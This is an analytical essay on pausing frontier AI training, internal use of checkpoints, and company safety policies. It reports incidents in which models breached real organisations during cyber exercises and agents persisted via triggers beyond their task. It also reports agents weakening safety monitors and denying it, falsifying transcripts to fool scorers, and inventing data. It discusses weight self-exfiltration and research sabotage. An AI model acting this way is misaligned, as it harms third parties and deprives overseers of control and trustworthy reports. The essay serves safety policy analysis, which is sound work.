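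After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises, had left the test machines connected.

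Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the worst case involved Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's internet domain. The model attacked the real company in four runs, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In two of those runs it wrongly concluded that the organisers had included the company on purpose. Anthropic said this was the only incident in which a model continued after working out that the target was probably real.

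In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public package index. The index's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model had used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In Anthropic's third case, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

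Being able to withdraw a model is of little use until someone knows there is a reason to. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review, but about three months had passed since the earliest incidents. Two of the organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

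Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which would be a very good safety record for a person. But a developer that runs evaluations on this scale should expect an occasional incident, and those incidents harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. They did what the exercise asked, mostly in the false belief that the targets were simulated. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. More alignment training might have restrained those agents. It would have helped less in Anthropic's exercises, where even an obedient model could have caused harm by following its instructions on a misconfigured machine.

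Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack also set up automatic triggers, which kept sending information to other agents after the agent that built them had stopped running. Control Room wouldn't remove triggers of this kind, so someone would have to find them.

### Misuse by insiders

In the incidents so far, nobody at the company intended the harm. A malicious insider could also cause harm deliberately, using a model that does exactly what it is asked. Alignment training helps in this case only if it has taught the model to refuse such requests. Helpful-only versions won't refuse, and pausing a training run doesn't remove them.

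Safeguards against a misbehaving model can fail against a malicious user. The monitor OpenAI built for its long-horizon model alerts the user, who can let the work continue. This is sensible when an honest engineer is supervising a misbehaving model. But an engineer who is the attacker can ignore the alert, so a second person needs to see it.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account can do much the same as the employee. Transformer considers this a real risk because AI companies' cybersecurity is poor. Each additional employee with access adds another account to protect. The evidence for this risk is weaker than for unauthorised action by models, since none of the incidents described here involved a malicious employee. A developer could reduce the risk during a pause by restricting helpful-only copies to the few people whose tests require them, with little disruption to ordinary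 engineering work.

### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its monitors, train it to stop refusing requests, or continue the training that the developer paused. The developer can't withdraw the stolen copy.

Checkpoint files are large but easy to carry. At two bytes per weight, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. A model 30 times its size would take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

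Ending internal use of a checkpoint would somewhat reduce the risk of theft, because fewer servers would hold the decrypted weights and fewer people would need access to them. Some risk would remain, since a thief can take a checkpoint that nobody is using. Deleting checkpoints the company no longer needs would reduce the risk more, but the company couldn't then study them or resume training from them.

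A model might also steal its own weights. Transformer warns that an escaped model might copy them to a server outside the company's control, along with the code needed to train it further. In July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI's list of what the agents obtained includes credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but no model weights. The company quarantined the research model's weights after the attack. The agents were trying to get a better score, and copying themselves wouldn't obviously have helped with that. Their access to the cluster is still a reason for a developer to keep weights on systems its agents can't reach, even if the agents take over the machines they run on.

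### Quiet damage to research and code

A model that helps with research could sabotage the developer's own work by altering some numbers, leaving out an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end. This may go unnoticed, whereas an attack on another company eventually attracts attention. Transformer reports that people in the industry worry most about this kind of sabotage because it is so hard to detect in work where nobody yet knows the right answer.

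A model can mislead its users without planning to sabotage anyone. In one case that Mediafax describes, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent couldn't find some historical data, so it proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training, and in 0.27% during Astra's. That is an eightfold improvement, but still about one summary in 370. Both rates come from training, so the rate in ordinary office work could be higher or lower.

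Another internal model failed to obtain the revenue figures it was looking for, made some up and attributed them to the website the user had specified. OpenAI discovered the incident ten days later, which is long enough for a false figure to get into a report and for other people to start relying on it.

Models have also interfered with safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two internal agents weakened safety monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work, and one denied it when the user asked. OpenAI didn't rate either case at its highest severity, and neither run stopped automatically. The company says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. A low count of alerts is less reassuring after cases like these, because an agent may have switched off or silenced the monitor.

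The records of what a model did can also be wrong. In the July attack, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive people. But false entries could still mislead people who rely on the same transcripts to investigate an incident.

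Withdrawing the checkpoint prevents further damage of this kind but doesn't undo the damage already done. Engineers then have to review the code and results the model produced, preferably without its help. At Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by June, that could mean rechecking most of the recent work.

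## What a further or larger training run adds

If a developer only runs a checkpoint, the model keeps the faults it already has. Further training can remove some of them, but it can also give the model untested abilities, change how it tends to behave, and leave the company with new weights to guard.

### New abilities

RL can add a lot of ability in a few weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the company Reflection. Reflection ran RL for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and generated over 100 million rollouts. Beam's scores kept improving as Reflection added more RL, "with no sign of a plateau". A developer that resumes a paused run therefore can't assume the model has almost stopped improving.

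It is less clear how much of the ability that RL adds is new. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem in 5% of attempts. In 32 independent attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). If RL raises the success rate on a single attempt to 81%, the trained model does in one attempt what the old checkpoint could do in 32. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* calls this sharpening and reports it when RL followed training on worked solutions. The model then solved more problems on the first attempt but slightly fewer within 32. Applying RL directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both figures, so RL had apparently taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

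Sharpening can still make a model more dangerous by making it more reliable. A mathematician can let a model try 32 times and keep the proof that works, but an agent breaking into a network may set off an alarm with its first mistake. Reliability also matters in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. So a checkpoint might nearly always fail at a long attack before a pause and usually succeed after a modest amount of further RL.

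### Changes in behaviour

A model's abilities usually grow during training, but its tendencies can rise and then fall. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the same 76 tasks, which check whether the model's answers express ideas such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more.

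| Checkpoint | Share of answers counted |
|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
| After pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% |
| RL step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A developer that tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in between. If it had paused at step 200 and given its staff the latest checkpoint, they would have been using the worst of the 16. More training would have improved the model, but nobody could have known that at step 200.

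The exact peak is probably partly noise. The jump from 34.2% at step 175 to 46.1% comes from only nine tasks. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If later checkpoints wrote longer reasoning, the cut-off could have exaggerated the fall. But the rate stayed above its starting point at every checkpoint from the second stage of post-training to RL step 600, which is hard to explain by one or two noisy scores. The study is weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, because it measures what a small model writes about imagined situations.

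Further training can also change a tendency in a direction that is hard to predict. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked, through two later stages of training, unintended habits that models had picked up from their worked examples. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. The paper found no simple way to predict the changes.

Even neighbouring checkpoints can differ. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that engineers working on Copilot, a coding assistant, scored many checkpoints from two RL runs on a quick benchmark with a maximum of 19 points. Scores ranged from 14 to at least 18 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. The engineers shipped the top-scoring checkpoint from each run. That is sensible for a product, but if a developer picked the best of many checkpoints on a safety test, the high score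 would partly reflect luck. The developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks before relying on the score.

Training can also make the tests less informative. In an experimental RL run that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. The same rise in awareness would lower its measured misbehaviour rate from 9.8% to 7.9%, although it would behave no better in real use. That distortion is modest, but at 80% awareness the measured rate would be 2%. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs call for tracking whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

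Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity may need updating too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked a model's internal features by importance at successive checkpoints. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the model learned from worked examples, but under RL many of the top features changed from one checkpoint to the next. The paper didn't study safety monitors, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a developer should check that a detector built for an earlier checkpoint works on the current one.

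### New weights to guard

When an agent misbehaves because of its instructions, the developer can change them, but a tendency trained into the weights carries over to every later copy and may spread to other models. Reflection, for example, merged specialised versions of Beam through distillation, in which one model learns from others. If one of those versions has a fault, the merged model may learn it.

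A developer that deletes a faulty checkpoint also needs to know what came from it. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a training process in which staff can easily find every downstream use of a misaligned model and remove the effects if necessary.

A resumed run adds to this record each time it saves a checkpoint. A run of 1,400 steps that saves every 50 steps leaves 28 new sets of weights. Some may behave worse than the final model, as the Olmo checkpoint at step 200 did, and a thief could use any of them.

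### Testing at intervals

Companies have tried to catch changes during training by testing models each time effective compute grows by a set factor. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, and an early version of Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase. The reasoning is that performance tends to improve roughly with the logarithm of compute. If so, each doubling yields roughly the same gain, whether it takes a day or a month.

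In a 100-day run on fixed hardware, ignoring any gain from better algorithms, total computation grows in proportion to time, so doublings fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. If tests are scheduled at each doubling, half the computation takes place after the day 50 test, with no other test until the run ends. With tests at fourfold increases, the last test before the end would be on day 25.

The example counts only the computation within the run. If a developer counts from the start of pretraining instead, an RL run may never reach the next doubling. The rules of thumb for computation give a rough idea for Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time:

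- Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens: 6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- RL, if the 100 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and the trainer used each token once: (2 + 6) × (23.4 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

On these assumptions, RL took about 6% as much computation as pretraining. Even with 100,000 tokens per rollout, it would have taken about 56% as much. A rule that calls for a test each time total computation doubles would have scheduled none during four weeks of RL in which the model kept getting better. A developer could give RL more weight when calculating effective compute, but to set that weight it would need the tests to find out how much ability RL adds.

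A safety buffer can cover part of the gap between tests. Under its early policy, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning somewhat below the level of ability that worried it, so that a model was less likely to cross that level unnoticed. This works if the model's ability doesn't outgrow the buffer before the next test. A buffer helps less with a model's tendencies, which can move in either direction.

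OpenAI now also requires evidence at particular decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. The paper reports that a member of another team must write a dissenting report on each case, looking for flaws, and that any senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI also evaluates models during training for monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

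Anthropic also tied its 24-hour review of Mythos to a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically include tests during training and before and after deployment.

A review before each big decision ensures that someone looks at the model before its training or access changes, but it doesn't help much on day 70 of an uninterrupted run. Testing every ten days would give the 100-day run five tests in its second half instead of one. Full tests that often would be expensive, but a developer could do what the Copilot engineers did and run a quick test on many checkpoints, with a full test whenever the quick result changes sharply.

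### Small runs and large runs

Pausing only the largest runs relies on small runs being unlikely to change a model much. The evidence on RL is against this. Beam's RL was probably small next to its pretraining, and the Olmo model's answers changed considerably within 200 RL steps. A short RL run on a strong checkpoint may well change the model's behaviour more than a much larger amount of pretraining would.

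The largest pretraining runs still deserve special care because they may produce abilities no earlier model had. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed addressing this by setting limits according to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

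The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for a set of OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. This small change in prediction apparently came with a very large change in what the model could do. Pachocki had already written in a September essay for OpenAI that systems in the next few years were likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones.

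A limit on perplexity would at least depend on the model rather than the size of the run. But Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. So his measure could miss much of what RL adds, as counting computation does. Developers also use different test data, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify figures from OpenAI's private code.

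OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations and focusing the test for passing the first limit on monitorability. This is a better criterion than perplexity alone because it also applies to RL. But the company hasn't settled the details. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's proposal left open what milestone a developer would have to meet, how to measure it and who would verify it.

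Companies have held back different kinds of training. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August while it continued smaller ones.

OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to supply evidence for a decision about the large one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the company was using them to assess how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. This is a strong argument against stopping all training. A developer can repeat a small run with a different grader, examine a larger share of the rollouts closely, and discard the result if it goes wrong. Without such runs, its decision about the large run would be mostly guesswork.

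But small runs from the same checkpoint can give very different results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two of eight RL runs from one checkpoint reached scores of 25 and 26, while the other six ended between 1 and 5.5. Of eight runs from a later checkpoint, six scored above 20 and the other two scored 0 and 1.5. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, two runs from an early checkpoint had nearly identical rewards during training, yet one model improved on the test problems and the other barely did. This instability went away at later checkpoints in that experiment, so it may be less serious for the strong models that companies paused in 2026.

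Those experiments measured ability, but the same caution applies to safety. If one run in eight produces a bad tendency, a developer has a 67% chance of missing it in three small runs. No number of small runs will reveal a fault that appears only in a more capable model or, as with OpenAI's long-horizon model, in long sessions.

The size of a run is therefore a poor way to decide whether it can continue. The starting checkpoint's ability and the tools the model gets during training matter more. A developer could let small runs on older, weaker models go ahead with little delay, because the resulting models will probably still be weaker than ones it already knows well. A small RL run on its strongest checkpoint, with access to coding tools, should go through much the same review as a large one.

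### Preparing before the run

A developer can do much of this review before the run starts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer first set a limit on acceptable risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then works out step by step how the harm could happen, and turns the limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. The first threshold in each pair is for the danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and the second is for the safeguards, such as how often containment holds under attack. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second.

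None of this requires the finished model. Developers can also use scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, to predict what safeguards they will need. During training and before deployment, they then only have to measure how dangerous the model actually is and run open-ended tests for risks that nobody thought of.

Those two jobs may be the hardest part, though. Campos and colleagues cite models that accept very long inputs as an example. A developer might plan for a model that learned about biological weapons during training, but overlook one that could learn about them from documents a user supplied later. Scaling laws also predict a model's abilities better than its tendencies. Someone who extrapolated from the first 200 RL steps of the Olmo model would have expected its answers to get worse, but they improved. Preparation therefore can't replace tests during the run.

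Preparation does reduce what a developer loses by stopping. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer pause development whenever its safeguards fall short of the required level. A developer that discovers the shortfall before the run begins loses only the time it takes to fix the safeguards, while one that discovers it on day 80 has already used 80 days of computation on a model that its staff are waiting to use.

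## Whether internal use undoes a training pause

While a training run is paused, researchers can keep preparing the next one, and a strong checkpoint may help them do it faster. One objection to internal use is therefore that it undoes much of the pause. Even if the checkpoint's weights stay fixed for six months, the next run starts with better methods, code and data than the paused run had.

Staff can ask agents to write and debug training software, compare methods in small experiments, build RL tasks, or generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions for a later model to learn from. If an agent writes 500 coding tasks in a week, each with automatic tests, it hasn't trained a model, but the company can use the tasks for training as soon as the pause ends.

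By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. Researchers have since relied on them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny share of what agents do.

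OpenAI's researchers kept experimenting while the company held back its largest planned RL run. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when that run was on hold for most of the month. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

On August 7 OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and most of the chips this freed went to other models. In the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the RL workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power subject to new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

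### How much faster research goes

Measures of how much AI contributes to research count different things. In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from its share of the work, since the tasks that are easiest to hand over may not be the ones that limit the pace of research.

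OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, however, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Such a system can save a researcher a lot of time, but it can't keep the research going without people.

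Neither figure measures how fast the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this from the company's internal data. After 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

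METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The staff METR interviewed said AI mostly helped researchers and seldom contributed entirely on its own.

Anthropic's own published estimates were below a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports them as at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.) METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People outside the company who track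 only released models would have seen less acceleration.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* attributes the speed-up to unreleased models. They can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, so the third came too late to contribute much to the year's progress. The third model is better evidence that research had sped up than of what caused the speed-up.

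There are good reasons to doubt the doubling. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

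Staff surveys don't help much. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

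A doubling is a fair central assumption for tasks with clear answers, then, and perhaps too high for research as a whole.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can illustrate how much a pause of a given length might leave undone. Its results are not forecasts, because its inputs are assumptions.

Assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year of research a developer needs a third of the computation to train an equally capable model. Let *t* be the length of the pause in years and *s* the pace of research relative to normal. By the end of the pause, research has multiplied the effective compute available from the same chips by

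3^(*s* × *t*).

| Length of the training pause | Gain at the normal research pace (*s* = 1) | Gain if internal use doubles the pace (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4% | 9% |
| Six months | 73% | 200% |

Six months at the normal pace of threefold growth a year would multiply the next run's effective compute by 3^0.5 ≈ 1.73. Doubling the pace would raise that factor to 3^1 = 3.

Most of the argument about internal use is about the difference between the two columns. Six months of ordinary research would add 73% even if nobody used AI. Banning only the newest checkpoint wouldn't bring the pace back to normal, because staff could go back to the previous model. If that model gave them 1.7 times the normal pace, the six-month gain would be about 154% instead of 200%.

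Suppose the postponed run would have taken 90 days. After six months of research at double pace, the developer could train an equally capable model in 30 days on the same chips, recovering 60 days of a delay of about 180. After six months of research at the normal pace, it would need 52 days and recover 38. On these numbers, internal use makes the pause less effective, but the postponed model still arrives about four months late.

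The developer might well use all 90 days anyway and train a model far beyond the one it postponed. The pause would then have provided extra time before a larger jump in ability, which could be harder to prepare for. The pause wouldn't have caused that extra ability, though, because the researchers would have made the same improvements without it.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

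- **Experiments need chips.** Researchers find better algorithms partly by training small models. A pause that stopped small runs as well would push the research pace below normal, whatever help the staff had.
- **Other work holds research up.** If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a discussion of an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter similarly observed that teams could test more product ideas with AI but found good ones about as often as before.
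- **The pace isn't constant.** Without a pause, each new checkpoint might speed up research further. During a pause the staff are stuck with the checkpoints they have, so the pause does interrupt the feedback from better models to faster research. The table misses this benefit because it compares only what happens during the pause.
- **Efficiency isn't the only gain.** New RL tasks and synthetic data could teach a model things that no saving in computation would capture. On the other hand, faulty or sabotaged work by the checkpoint would reduce the gain.

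The third omission is probably the most important for a long pause. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. If each new model is about to make research much faster, freezing the weights is quite valuable even when staff keep using the current model.

### Securing an environment or slowing the field

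How much internal use undermines a pause depends on what the pause is for. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A pause like that succeeds if the repaired environment stays secure, even if a researcher on another team spends those two weeks finding a better training method.

Fixing the problem may also require using the strongest checkpoint. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the chips used for RL on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A sandbox that contains a weaker model may fail to contain Astra, and the developer would rather discover that in a test than in a training run with thousands of agents.

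Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar case for alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. He compares studying the alignment of the much weaker models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a developer that denied its researchers access to its best models during a pause would waste much of the time it had gained.

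Stopping all internal use would also hurt the people defending the company's systems. OpenAI staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams there have seen attendance fall at the office hours they held to help researchers with experiments, and one has stopped holding them. If the company withdrew every agent in the week after a breach, its engineers would lose that help when they had the most to fix, and some of the human support that agents had replaced would be gone.

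These are good arguments for using a checkpoint on safety work, but they don't justify unrestricted use. Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, because a more reliable sandbox also lets the developer run more rollouts, and a tool that finds faulty training tasks makes the next model more capable as well as safer. OpenAI makes the converse point when it argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A developer that exempts safety work from a restriction should therefore list the jobs it allows. The list could include attacking the new sandbox and checking security patches, but exclude writing pretraining code and generating training data.

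If the purpose is to slow the whole field, the objection is much stronger. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily at the same time as the company published its figures on faster research. The concern then is the speed of research itself, which internal use directly increases. A pause that stopped large training runs but let agents keep improving algorithms would miss much of what it was meant to slow.

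A single company can't slow the field by giving up internal use, because its competitors would continue. Some of its own safety work would also suffer. The same objection applies to one company pausing training, so it is more a reason for joint rules than for each company to do nothing.

### What public proposals would stop

In the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It didn't ask them to stop using GPT-4 or weaker models internally. That omission mattered less in 2023 than it would today, because models could do far less of the research then.

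Elon Musk's response to Amodei in September 2026 would let even more work continue. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers. But a company that used its best model for research without releasing it would still have all the feedback described above, and outsiders would know less about how far ahead it was.

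Two proposals treat automated research as a central danger, but neither sets a specific limit on internal use. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July 2026, warns of "a real risk" that progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. The text, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, mainly argues that industry and governments may need the option to slow down to gain time, and that the technical and governance tools for doing so don't yet exist.

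In his September essay, Amodei gives AI's growing role in building its successors as one of his two reasons for slowing down. But he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposes evaluators embedded in each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. Limits on "unchecked AI progress" could cover research with internal models, but the phrase is not specific enough to tell.

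In its 2025 report on internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research warned that a company could use its own AI systems to automate research out of public view. It recommended policies and oversight for internal use but did not propose a general pause.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a much stricter rule in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard proposed this to show what a company should accept if it claims that slowing down is necessary, though he doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself. The rule would restrict the use that speeds up the leader's next run, but it would also help competitors catch up, and the frontier would still advance once one of them overtook the leader. The rule also conflicts with the decision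 to keep a model from the public because of its hacking ability.

By the end of November, Amodei had moved closer to supporting limits on internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile summary of Amodei's essay. He suggests that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days and require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

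In the illustrative model, if a new AI model would raise the research pace from twice to three times normal, waiting 14 days to use it would leave effective compute about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and waiting 90 days would leave it about 24% lower. A two-week wait would therefore mainly give people time to study the AI model before relying on it. A 90-day wait would also noticeably slow research, especially if each new AI model speeds up research more than the last.

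The effect of a waiting period also depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models over about three months. If a new model is ready every six weeks, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research for a third of that time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, each model's successor would be ready before researchers could use that model to build anything, so they would always be working at least one generation behind the newest model.

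Neither wait would do much to limit the use of a checkpoint left over from a paused run. Researchers could use that checkpoint to prepare the next run after 90 days at most, unless the government agency in Amodei's proposal extended the wait. In a six-month pause, they would have about three months for this work.

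## What company safety policies require

Amodei's waiting periods would be based on time, whereas the safety policies AI companies have already adopted mostly depend on capability thresholds. When a training run is paused, staff need to know what the policy requires before release, before internal deployment and before training resumes. The policies are clearest about release and often vague about internal deployment, which may well be the first decision staff face.

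### High and Critical models at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds apply only to abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger considerably worse and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

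In cybersecurity, for example, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

| Level | Before release | Before internal deployment | Before training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Security controls | Security controls |
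| High, cybersecurity | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if the deployment is large-scale | Security controls |
| High, self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls |
| Critical, any category | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model | Probably the same, though the wording is ambiguous | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

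Security controls such as encryption, access logs and strict limits on who can open the weights protect against theft and unauthorised access, but they do little to restrain the model itself.

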